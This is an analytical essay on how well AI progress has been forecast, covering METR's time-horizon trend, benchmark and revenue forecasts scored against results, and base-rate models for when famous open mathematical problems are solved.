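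### METR's time horizon

METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that tests AI systems, measures the length of the tasks a system can do instead of its loss. It times skilled people on software tasks and has AI systems attempt the same ones. For each system, it fits a curve of success rate against human working time. The system's 50% time horizon is the working time at which the curve crosses 50%. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* says that a two-hour horizon describes how hard the tasks are, not how long the system works alone. AI systems usually finish such tasks several times faster than people.

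METR's original chart, from March 2025, showed the horizon doubling about every seven months since 2019. In January 2026, METR (2026) re-estimated the trend with 228 tasks instead of 170. The best system then was Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, with a horizon of 320 minutes and an interval from 170 to 729 minutes. If the horizon doubles every d days, its successor's horizon a year later should be 320 minutes × 2^(365/d). This forecast depends heavily on which years are used to estimate d.

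| Years used for the trend | Doubling time | Implied horizon in late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | About 19 hours |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | About 37 hours |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | About 92 hours |

METR published its next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), in November. Citing The Information, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can do tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the doubling time is now about 3.6 months. If a work week is 40 hours, the middle row was very close. METR's interval for that row's doubling time, 107 to 161 days, implies 26 to 57 hours. The three rows span a much wider range, so the choice of years mattered more than the statistical error within any one choice.

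Choosing correctly in January would have been hard. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) started from the long-run trend, which implied a bit less than 20 hours by the end of 2026. Cotra raised the median forecast only to 24 hours in case progress had sped up.

The same calculation from November 2026 gives a forecast for November 2027. A doubling time of 3.6 months means 3.3 doublings a year, or a tenfold increase, from 40 hours to about 400, which is ten weeks of full-time work. METR's January interval of 107 to 161 days, used as a rough guide to the uncertainty, gives a range of about 190 to 430 hours. The forecast is near the top of that range because 3.6 months, about 110 days, is near the fast end of METR's interval.

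That range excludes uncertainty about the starting point. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reworked METR's analysis to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error as large as the differences between the people METR timed would shift every horizon up or down by a factor of 2.3. With that error included, the forecast for November 2027 ranges from about 80 to 980 hours.

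### A measuring stick that runs out

The measurement is weakest for long tasks. In January METR had 31 tasks that it thought would take a person eight hours or more, but it had timed people on only five of them. Claude Opus 4.6, released less than three months after Opus 4.5, had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. By May METR was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The November update added much longer tasks, which may account for part of any change since January.

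Cotra doubts that the measure will stay meaningful for much longer. Nobody can usefully split a one-hour bug fix among several people, but a project that takes months usually splits into pieces of a few weeks each. If so, an AI system that can reliably do 80-hour tasks might already manage much larger projects by dividing them up, and going from 400 hours to 800 might be a smaller step than going from four to eight. Cotra thinks this probably won't fully work, because dividing up a six-month project cleanly is itself a long and difficult task.

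Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that a task's difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of the time it takes humans. They found that difficulty hardly rises between about 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Dropping the assumption also improved predictions of success on held-out tasks, as measured by proper scoring rules.

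Critics also disagree about the shape of the curve. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) proposes an alternative to METR's exponential. FAI's *Empiricists vs. Extrapolators* (2026) describes this alternative as an S-curve about to level off, and notes that OpenAI and Anthropic released models that contradicted it on the day the paper came out. Those releases are strong evidence against an early plateau, but they do little to show that the exponential will hold over the long run. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* fits four reasonable models to METR's data and finds that they fit about equally well but give very different forecasts.

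METR says it didn't fit an S-curve because the start of one looks just like an exponential, so tiny differences in the data would greatly change the predicted ceiling. This is a good reason to leave the ceiling out of a one-year forecast, but it isn't evidence that there is no ceiling.

### Why the trend sped up after 2024

Several changes could have made the recent slope steeper than the old one. One is that AI companies began using much more reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for success and works best where a computer can check the answer. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) credits this with the gains in coding and mathematics. METR's tasks are mostly software tasks with automatic checks, so this training should have improved performance on them most.

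Some of the early acceleration may come from the flat stretch that Nguyen and Fithian found, a range of task lengths where extra minutes added little difficulty. The horizon on METR's tasks rose from about 6 minutes for GPT-4o, in 2024, to about 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in early 2025. Any trend that starts in 2024 includes that rise, much of which was within the flat stretch. The flat stretch doesn't explain the later rise from 320 minutes to a work week, which was well above that range and still took only about a year.

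In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, ryan_greenblatt (August 2025) put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 in 2024 and 135 in 2025. Forecasters had to decide whether the faster rate would last. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) admits to often forecasting a rate between the old and new trends, but progress stayed on the faster one.

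A newer explanation is that AI systems are speeding up AI research. METR examined Anthropic's internal data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR found that progress was roughly twice as fast as it was from March 2024 to October 2025, with an interval from 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI probably caused more than half of the acceleration. Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

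The time horizon doesn't obviously show the same doubling of speed. Its reported doubling time in November, 3.6 months, was between METR's two January estimates for recent years. The finding about Anthropic concerns a single company and rests partly on a different measure, the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number. Progress can double in speed on one measure without doing so on another, so a forecaster who expects acceleration should say which measure will accelerate.

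If AI research is accelerating itself, the random-walk formula will understate the forecast errors, because it assumes a constant average change. Also, no technology in Farmer and Lafond's data improved nearly as fast as METR's time horizon, which is growing tenfold each year. The fastest, DNA sequencing, became about 57% cheaper each year.

### Why percentages mislead

Most AI benchmarks give a percentage score, and percentages are awkward to extrapolate because they must stay between 0 and 100. Todd says some forecasts were too low because forecasters treated a rise from 2% to 4% as equal to a rise from 10% to 12%. When progress is steady on a logarithmic scale, a rise from 2% to 4% is equal to a rise from 10% to 20%.

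Odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, make this more precise. Going from 2% to 4% multiplies the odds by 2.04 and going from 10% to 20% multiplies them by 2.25, but going from 10% to 12% multiplies them by only 1.23. Suppose a score starts at 1% and its odds double every three months. The score will be 14% after one year and 72% after two. A forecaster who saw the 13-point gain in the first year and expected the same gain in the second would predict 27%.

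Benchmark scores can rise within months, as they did on ARC-AGI-3, a reasoning test in which an AI system has to work out how unfamiliar, game-like environments behave. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, people could solve every environment, but the leading models scored under 1%. In November the foundation verified a score of 100% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra in a set-up adapted for OpenAI's models. The same model scored 70.3% in the standard set-up.

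Even by the standard score, the odds grew more than 230-fold in eight months, doubling about once a month. Nobody could have inferred that rate from the March results, because a model scoring under 1% could have been one small improvement away from solving many of the environments, or nowhere near it. By November the adapted set-up had reached 100%, so its score couldn't rise however much the next model improved.

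Forecasts and rules about "the score on ARC-AGI-3" are also ambiguous unless they state the set-up around the model. The same model's scores differed by 30 points between the two set-ups, so whether it crossed a 90% threshold would have depended on a detail that whoever wrote the threshold might not have thought to specify.

### What a trend can name

Fast growth makes levels hard to forecast a year ahead, but it makes the date of passing a given level less sensitive to measurement errors, so a trend can still give a useful date. Suppose a company wants a protection in place before its models reach a 160-hour horizon, about a month of full-time work. From 40 hours, that takes two doublings, or about seven months at the November rate. If the true starting level is 2.3 times higher or lower, the date moves by only about four months, because the trend covers a factor of 2.3 in that time. At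 the old rate of one doubling every seven months, the same error would move the date by more than eight months.

The projected date for reaching a given time horizon doesn't show which tasks a model will be able to do by then. METR gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon was then about 2 hours 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Because the curve describes average performance, a planner worried about a particular dangerous task can't use it to predict which of these groups the task will be in.

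Trends in one field are also a poor guide to levels in another. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) found that time horizons for visually navigating programs and websites were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software and reasoning, but were growing at similar rates. If horizons double every four months, computer use is about two years behind. Self-driving was improving much more slowly, at 0.6 doublings a year.

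The gap between tests and ordinary work may be just as wide. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared horizons estimated from benchmarks with figures OpenAI and Google published about their own staff's use of AI. At an 80% success rate, the benchmark horizons for the same models were 33 times longer than OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times longer than Google's. Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than extrapolations of METR's chart would predict.

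The comparison is rough because staff can give an AI system vague or impossible tasks, which METR tries to keep out of its tests. Even a modest share of these tasks makes an 80% success rate very hard to reach. But real work includes vague tasks, so the internal figures are probably the better guide to how much work AI can take over. The benchmark may still be the better guide for a safety threshold, since an attacker can choose tasks that are well defined and easy to check.

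METR has started to test work that needs judgement. Newsroom America reports that in the November update, models designed new AI evaluations and METR's staff found none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results are useful starting points, but a first measurement can't show a trend, and the scores may stay low for years or rise as quickly as those on ARC-AGI-3.

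Even the time horizon has existed only since 2025. A forecaster in 2022 couldn't have extended the trend, because nobody had yet thought of measuring AI that way. METR later calculated values for models going back to 2019, which makes the trend look as if anyone could have followed it all along.

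## How forecasts of AI progress have scored

To tell whether people foresaw AI progress, we need predictions they wrote down beforehand, because a trend calculated afterwards doesn't show that anyone expected it. Since 2022, several groups have collected enough of these predictions to score. Forecasts of benchmark scores and revenue were mostly too low, while forecasts of AI's effects on politics and public opinion were more often too high.

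### Superforecasters and experts in 2022

In 2022, 169 superforecasters and subject experts took part in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which had 172 questions on subjects such as AI, climate change and nuclear weapons. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the 38 questions that now have answers. Four of them were about AI test results, and both the superforecasters and the experts had thought the actual results unlikely.

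| What happened | Probability from superforecasters | Probability from experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (multiple-choice exams in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The surprise over the four questions adds up to about 15 bits for the superforecasters and 9 for the experts. Treating the questions as independent, which they weren't, the superforecasters gave these results a chance of about one in 32,000. The Olympiad result alone accounted for 5.4 of their 15 bits.

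The superforecasters weren't pessimistic about technology in general. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50. They expected machines to capture 320,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, but the machines captured about 10,000. The experts were even further off on both.

Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and individual forecasters in both failed to beat a formula that extended the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than individual forecasts but still didn't beat the formula. The Forecasting Research Institute notes that many of the questions were about unlikely events or slow-moving quantities, which simple formulas tend to predict well.

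Participants' accuracy on the short-run questions had almost no correlation with their estimates of existential risk by 2100, so these scores don't help anyone decide whose view of larger risks to trust.

### The LEAP panel

The Forecasting Research Institute launched the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) in June 2025 and plans to collect forecasts from it every month for three years. The institute says the panel has 339 experts from computer science, industry, economics and policy, 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that most of the panel's forecasts were for far less progress than the heads of AI companies were predicting. About half of the variation in the experts' forecasts came from disagreement between them, and half from each expert's own uncertainty.

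The first results suggest that the median expert was too cautious. In a survey in late 2025, the median expert expected the best score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, to reach 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed.

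That score is less precise than it looks. A reader commented that the set had only 15 hard problems, so GPT-5.2 had solved five. A model with a true success rate of 14% would solve at least five about 5% of the time. The question also counts the best score by any model, which makes a high score by chance more likely.

The forecasting error on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems whose answers a computer can check, is much too large to be luck. Only 23% of the experts and 6% of the public expected AI to have mastered it by the end of 2030. Todd, who joined the panel in August 2025, expected faster progress than most and forecast 32% for the end of 2026 and 97% for 2030. Models scored 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026.

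### Todd's scorecard

In October 2026 Todd compared several groups' forecasts with 18 months of results.

| Quantity | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, end of 2026 | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, end of 2026 | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Time horizon at 80% success, end of 2026 | 3 hours (most forecasters), 6 hours (Todd) | Passed 3 hours in April 2026 |
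| Share of work tasks done with AI's help, end of 2025 | 4% (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic together, end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Todd found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated AI progress the most, and that AI experts had done somewhat better. Company leaders were the main group to overestimate progress, though only slightly. Developments they expected within six months typically took six to 18 months.

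Of Todd's own forecasts, three of the five that Todd counted were within the stated interval, and two were much too low. Todd's median forecast of $225 billion for the leading companies' revenue at the end of 2026 may turn out too high. Like most forecasters, Todd expected no large effect on GDP or employment by this point, and there hasn't been one.

Scoring forecasts for the end of 2026 in October may make the errors look more one-sided than they are. By then, the real figure may already have passed the forecasts that were too low, but no forecast can be shown to be too high until the year is over. The timing can't explain a score of 94% where Todd expected 32%, but it could easily change the overall count of high and low misses.

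### Forecasts of 2025 by people who expected fast progress

Another group forecast benchmark results much more accurately. Around the end of 2024, the website AI Digest invited people to forecast AI's progress during 2025, and 421 did. Epoch AI, a research organisation that maintains FrontierMath, describes them as mostly junior AI professionals. Half expected that by 2030 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

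| Benchmark | Score when the survey opened | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research, where 1 is a strong human solution) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software faults) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (security competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

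Four of the five results were above the median forecast, two of them barely. If each result were equally likely to fall on either side, at least four would be above the median about 19% of the time, so this is very weak evidence of bias.

The FrontierMath forecast is especially impressive compared with Todd's. Todd forecast 32% for the end of 2026, but months earlier the median respondent had forecast 40% for the end of 2025. Respondents who expected human-level machines by 2030 did no better than those who expected them later, so a general belief in fast progress doesn't seem to fully explain the result.

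Epoch AI suggests two reasons for the 20-point miss on Cybench. Some respondents argued that the test was hard but did not extend the trend in its scores. Others expected companies to avoid publishing high scores on a hacking test that might bring more scrutiny. The forecast for SWE-bench Verified was too high, perhaps because respondents expected companies to train heavily for it. Together, the models Epoch AI had run on that test had solved 87% of its problems, so a single model would have had to do better than all of them combined to score 88%.

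Ajeya Cotra, who came third of the 421, overestimated almost every benchmark, so not everyone guesses too low. The main exception was FrontierMath. A week after Cotra's forecast, OpenAI announced a jump in that score from about 2% to 24%.

### Revenue and risk levels

The same respondents badly underestimated revenue. Their median forecast for the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI by the end of 2025 was $16 billion, and the actual figure was $30.4 billion. The survey had given them a starting figure of $4.7 billion, based partly on data from August 2024. Epoch AI puts the figure for the end of 2024 at about $6.4 billion.

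A forecast of $16 billion from a base of $4.7 billion implies growth of 3.4 times. The same growth from $6.4 billion would have given about $22 billion, so the old base accounts for about half of the miss in proportional terms. The rest came from underestimating growth, which was almost five times in a year. Cotra made much the same mistake, forecasting $17 billion.

Four questions were about OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its system for rating how dangerous its models are. On three of them, respondents gave a 60% chance that the cybersecurity rating would rise from low to medium, a 65% chance that the model autonomy rating would do the same, and a 30% chance that the rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks would rise from medium to high. All three ratings rose. The average Brier score for these three forecasts is 0.26, about the same as the 0.25 from answering 50%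 every time.

Respondents particularly underestimated how much models could help non-experts make biological weapons. They expected models to struggle to invent new threats, and Epoch AI thinks they were right, but the definition of "high" also covered giving meaningful help to someone with basic training. The fourth question, on persuasion, could not be scored because OpenAI removed that category in April 2025. Any forecast tied to a company's own rating carries this risk, however well the forecaster understands the technology, because the company can drop the rating.

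But respondents overestimated how many Americans would name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem. They expected 2%, and about 0.6% did.

### Surveys of AI researchers

AI Impacts has surveyed published AI researchers several times since 2016. Most of the dates they gave for AI milestones are still far off, but a few have passed. In the 2016 survey, the researchers expected AI to outperform people at translating languages by 2024 and at writing high-school essays by 2026. The translation date was roughly right. ChatGPT was writing passable school essays by the end of 2022, so the essay date was probably too late, though that depends on how good the essays have to be.

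Katja Grace and colleagues report in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) that AI researchers surveyed in 2023 gave a 50% chance of machines outperforming humans at every task by 2047, 13 years earlier than the date from the previous year's survey. When the question was about machines being able to do every *occupation*, the date was 2116. Machines that can do every task can presumably do every job, so most of the 69-year gap must come from the wording.

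*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* describes a consistent shift toward earlier dates across such surveys. If the same people made all the forecasts and could predict that shift, they should already have moved their dates earlier. But different people answer each survey, so some of the shift may come from changes in who replied. LEAP should help with this because it surveys the same panel each time.

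Question wording can still cause problems with a fixed panel. According to a discussion of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, the organisers revised their first LEAP report after a critic, titotal, identified an error in how they had framed one question. They had asked panellists to predict how the panel would later describe AI progress, then reported the answers as the chances of slow or rapid progress. The two can differ because panellists who all think rapid progress is 30% likely may still expect nearly the whole panel to agree afterwards on whether it happened.

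### Predictions of events within a year

The annual *State of AI Report*, led by the investor Nathan Benaich, ends with about ten predictions for the next twelve months. It has graded 69 of them since 2018, with 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. This is a hit rate of 48%, or 57% with half credit for partial hits. Only two of the most recent ten were full hits, the worst result of any set, although another five were partly right.

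The forecasters grade their own predictions, but they publish a reason for each grade so that others can disagree. They prefer bold predictions, so a score of 48% is more impressive than it would be for easy yes-or-no questions, but nobody can calculate how much more without a probability for each prediction.

Most of the misses were about timing. In 2018, for example, the report predicted that access to Taiwanese and South Korean chipmakers would become an explicit part of the US–China trade war. This didn't happen within the year, but by 2022 chips were at the centre of US export controls. A prediction that an event will happen within twelve months can be too early or wrong altogether, but it can't be too late.

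Boasts by famous people have the same bias. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks 11 of the loudest public predictions about AI and had graded five by September. Four had failed, including Elon Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. The one that came true was a gold medal at the Mathematical Olympiad, which superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance. On their own, the Ledger's results would suggest that people expect far too much of AI, the opposite of what the tournament results would suggest.

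### AI 2027 and the pace of progress

*AI 2027* is a detailed scenario that the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting non-profit, published in April 2025. In it, AI systems take over AI research and become superintelligent within about three years. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), Lifland and Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario, estimated that progress on the numbers it had forecast for 2025 was about 65% of the predicted pace. In July 2026 they raised the preliminary estimate to about 75%.

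At a pace of 75%, progress that takes a year in the scenario takes about 16 months in reality. The scenario has coding fully automated at the start of 2027, 21 months after publication. At 75% of the scenario's pace, full automation would take 28 months and arrive around August 2027, and at 65% it would arrive near the end of that year. Lifland and Kokotajlo expect it even later, because they think growth in computing power and research staff will slow.

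The average combines very different results. The scenario predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, against a forecast of $18 billion. METR's time horizon at 80% success grew at 104% of the pace in the authors' own model, but at only 66% of the pace in an erroneous graph they had published. Weighting every prediction equally, instead of every category, would have raised the February estimate from about 65% to a mean of 75% or a median of 84%.

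This scenario predicted much faster progress than other people's forecasts did, so progress can be slower than the scenario and still faster than almost everyone expected. Suppose the scenario has a capability arriving after 12 months and a typical expert expects it after 36. At 75% of the scenario's pace, it arrives after 16 months, which is four months later than in the scenario and 20 months earlier than the expert expected.

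Revenue has exceeded even the scenario's forecast, which was that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year by September 2026. Todd puts Anthropic's annual revenue at around $65 billion.

*AI 2027* also describes the course of events its authors considered most likely, which differs from a median forecast. The most likely date for a capability is often earlier than the median, the date by which it has a 50% chance of arriving, because there is a limit to how early it can arrive but delays can last for decades. The authors should therefore have expected events to fall somewhat behind the scenario. A better test would compare events with their median dates.

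### Technical and political forecasts

*AI 2027*'s lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, wrote a year-by-year story called "What 2026 Looks Like" in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT. Collier (2026) went through it with him in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*. He had predicted that developers would turn text predictors into chatbots, have them write "notes to self" before answering, and then organise them into what he called bureaucracies, with some AI systems checking the work of others. All of this happened, and 2026 became the year of the AI assistant, as he had predicted.

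Kokotajlo's forecast of what AI research would produce was partly successful. He told Collier that he made it by asking what the obvious next step was after each development. He foresaw agents but not how companies would make them. He expected developers to train language models on games such as Diplomacy, but they used coding, mathematics and web research instead. He also overestimated how fast companies would build new chip factories.

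His political forecasts were much less accurate. He expected a flood of AI propaganda, AI censorship that sorted people into separate bubbles, and an internet split between ideological groups. He says he "basically missed" on propaganda, though he remains unsure how much of it goes unnoticed. He may have erred partly because he assumed technology companies would keep increasing their moderation of political speech, and they then changed course.

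Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, argues that this pattern is general. Nardo thinks people who follow AI closely forecast well because they took straight lines on logarithmic graphs seriously, but there is no such line for how voters will react to an accident or whether the US and China will negotiate. *AI 2027* has the same weakness. It had China centralising its AI laboratories by mid-2026, but companies such as DeepSeek and Moonshot still compete. Nardo expects politics to matter more to AI from now on, which would make a good record of forecasting capabilities less useful.

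The evidence for Nardo's claim is weaker than it looks. Much of it comes from two documents with overlapping authors. The *State of AI Report* scored only 38% on geopolitics (with half credit for partial hits), but that score covers just four predictions. It scored 67% on policy. Its combined score for geopolitics and policy is 55%, compared with 67% for research and industry together.

Superforecasters became known for forecasting geopolitical events, but they have forecast AI benchmark results badly. Political events may therefore be more predictable than Nardo suggests, at least within a year and when forecasters have base rates to start from. A planner who needs both kinds of forecast might do better to ask different people for each.

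### Professional and machine forecasters

People have also tried to predict how quickly AI systems will improve at forecasting. *How well can large language models predict the future?*, by Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, quotes the statistician Nate Silver, who expected AI to take 10–15 years to match top human forecasters, and the economist Tyler Cowen, who expected one or two. Cowen was much closer. The forecaster de Neufville wrote in 2025 that language models couldn't compete with the best people on social and political questions, but he had changed his mind by August 2026.

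The professionals' lead on Metaculus grew from about 9 points in late 2024 to a peak of 20 points in mid-2025, then shrank suddenly. Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* gives a lead of only 1.25 points in spring 2026, with an interval from about 5 points ahead to 2 points behind, and the summer contest was almost a tie. Anyone who had extended the trend from the first half of 2025 would have expected the professionals to stay well ahead.

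The best individual people still outscore the best AI forecasters. Wilson reports that in the summer, four professionals finished above every AI forecaster, and professionals took six of the top ten places, down from nine in the spring. The choice of AI forecasters also matters, since a team of all 274 lost to the professionals by 12 points.

The evidence from ForecastBench is more open to dispute. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* compares current models with superforecasters' answers from 2024. Good Judgment objects in *Not So Fast* that superforecasters normally discuss questions in teams and update their answers, and that the study allowed neither. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the result, but the objection is reasonable. The Metaculus contest is the better comparison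 because the professionals and the machines answered the same new questions.

These contests average scores over many subjects, so they don't show whether machine forecasters would avoid the errors people make about AI progress. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) also lists questions that remain largely untested, such as how much one event would change the chance of another. A planner choosing between two safety rules needs that kind of forecast. Machine forecasts are, however, much cheaper and faster than those of a human team, which might cost thousands of dollars and take several weeks.

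### Why the errors lean one way

If forecasters underestimate AI progress out of habit, they should be able to stop. Todd had corrected the errors in method by the end of 2025 and made more accurate forecasts afterwards. In Steinhardt's experiment, machine learning researchers improved after one year of poor forecasts. Respondents to the 2025 survey made forecasts close to the actual results on most benchmarks.

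A fixed correction wouldn't have worked for every forecaster. Cotra felt that earlier forecasts had been too low on benchmarks, then overestimated progress on most of them in 2025 and underestimated the growth of METR's time horizon in 2026. Always guessing higher would have made the 2025 forecasts worse.

One piece of bad luck may also have affected many of the forecasters' scores. Epoch AI notes that results on the five benchmarks in its survey are strongly correlated, probably because the same underlying ability improves all of them. Separate exercises overlap too. Steinhardt's forecasters and those in the 2022 tournament both predicted MATH scores for some of the same years, so it would be more reasonable to count their misses as one surprise. The LEAP panel began forecasting in 2025, after the earlier misses were known, and its median expert was too low again. If each of these two surprises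 had a one-in-ten chance, a well-calibrated group would have both about 1% of the time. That is far more likely than one in 32,000, but it still suggests that luck isn't the whole explanation.

The choice of questions probably explains part of the rest. Researchers design benchmarks around tasks that models can't do yet but might soon, and companies then train their models to do better on them. A list of such tests will contain more sudden rises than a random sample of tasks people might want AI to do. The same forecasters who underestimated progress on these tests overestimated progress in climate technology, and people who expected rapid AI progress overestimated public concern about it.

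For a benchmark with several years of scores, a planner should start from the recent trend and allow for a larger error above it than below. The planner should not lower the forecast just because the result sounds implausible. Past results give no reason to make the same upward correction for political reactions or for events that somebody has announced will happen within a year. Later rounds of LEAP, on subjects such as robotics and labour, could show where else the correction applies, if the organisers wait for each deadline and score the forecasts that were too high as well as those that were too low.

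## Forecasting when open problems are solved and which way

Open problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science are a cleaner test of forecasters than benchmark scores. The question is exact, it stays the same for as long as people work on it, and a proof settles it for good. With benchmarks, companies train for the test, and the same model can score 70% or 100% depending on the set-up.

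AI did much of the work in solving several famous problems between early September and early December 2026. In September OpenAI published a proof that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can "blow up", meaning that speeds become infinite, when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. In October its AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a claim about how long computers need to solve a certain logic problem. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with the company's AI, Claude. The same day he and Tristan Buckmaster released a proof that Navier–Stokes solutions can blow up without an outside force. On 4 December an OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture by constructing shapes that can be matched to a four-dimensional sphere only if the match is allowed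 to have creases.

### A constant chance each year

The simplest way to forecast when a proof will be found is from how long other problems took, without considering the mathematics. A hazard rate is the chance per year that a problem still open will be solved. At a constant 1%, the chance that a problem is still open after t years is 0.99^t, so half of all problems are solved within 69 years, 37% are still open after 100, and 13% after 200. With a constant rate, a problem that has been open for 150 years is as likely to be solved in the next year as one posed today.

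The 1% figure comes from *On the distribution of time-to-proof of mathematical conjectures* (Hisano and Sornette, 2012), a response to a *New Scientist* article that had given P versus NP about a 50% chance of being solved by 2024. (P versus NP is the question of whether a computer can quickly find an answer to any problem whose answers it can quickly check.) The article used the waiting times of 18 solved problems, and leaving out unsolved problems makes waits look too short. If four of ten problems are solved after twenty years and the other six stay open for centuries, the typical wait calculated from the solved ones alone is twenty years.

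Hisano and Sornette took 144 conjectures from a list on Wikipedia, 60 solved and 84 still open in January 2012, and crudely simulated the history of mathematics. In the simulation, new conjectures appeared at a rate growing by 2% a year, as in the real data, and each got a random waiting time until it was solved. Giving every open conjecture a constant 1% chance of being solved each year produced solved and open conjectures much like the real ones, apart from about half a dozen that had taken unusually long. Three more complicated patterns fitted about as well, so Hisano and Sornette kept the constant rate, which was the simplest.

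They warn in their abstract that the process is too unstable, and the data too thin, "to allow for a meaningful conclusion". The list probably leaves out many conjectures that were resolved within a few years, before they could become famous. The number of mathematicians has also grown enormously. They used world population as a proxy for that number, and it grew at nearly 2% a year, about as fast as the supply of conjectures. The number of mathematicians per new conjecture may therefore have stayed roughly level, which would help to explain why the rate did too. AI systems can add provers far faster than anyone adds famous conjectures, so there was never a good reason to expect the rate to stay level once they started proving them.

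Hisano and Sornette nevertheless forecast a 41% chance that somebody would solve P versus NP by 2024. That is the chance of a solution within 53 years at a constant rate of 1% a year, counting from 1971, when Stephen Cook stated the problem precisely. But by 2012 the problem had already gone unsolved for 41 of those years, and the same rate gives only an 11% chance of a solution in the remaining twelve.

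A second collection of conjectures gives a lower rate. Bergal, in *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time*, fitted a half-life of 117 years, which means about 0.6% of open conjectures are resolved each year. Bergal notes that this rate could be too high because people may be more likely to remember an old conjecture if someone solved it, or too low because hard conjectures may become more notable.

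### When age counts

Lipton and Regan (2019), in *Predicting When P=NP is Resolved*, compare the constant rate with a rule in which a problem's age predicts its remaining life. If you come across a problem at a random moment in its life, there is a 50% chance that the moment falls in the middle half. The problem's remaining life is three times its present age at the start of that half, when a quarter of its life is over, and a third of its present age at the end, when three quarters are over. A problem that is t years old therefore has a 50% chance of staying open for between t/3 and 3t more years. By the same reasoning, the chance of a solution within the next s years is s/(t + s).

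The two models produce different forecasts for old problems. In January 2026 the Riemann hypothesis was 166 years old. Under the age rule, it had an even chance of staying unsolved for another 166 years, while under a constant rate of 1% a year the chance was 19%. Lipton and Regan calculate that the models start to conflict when a problem is about 87 years old.

People rarely encounter a problem at a random moment, as Lipton and Regan admit. Lipton heard of P versus NP within months of its precise statement, and by this rule should have expected it to be solved very soon. A better reason to consider a problem's age is that problems differ in difficulty. Suppose half of all problems have a 5% chance of being solved each year and half have a 0.5% chance. The average chance for a new problem is 2.75%. After a century, nearly all the easier ones have been solved, and the average for the problems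 still open is about 0.54%, even though no problem has become harder.

Laplace's rule gives almost the same numbers if each year counts as a success or a failure. After N years of failure, it gives a 1/(N + 2) chance of success in the next year.

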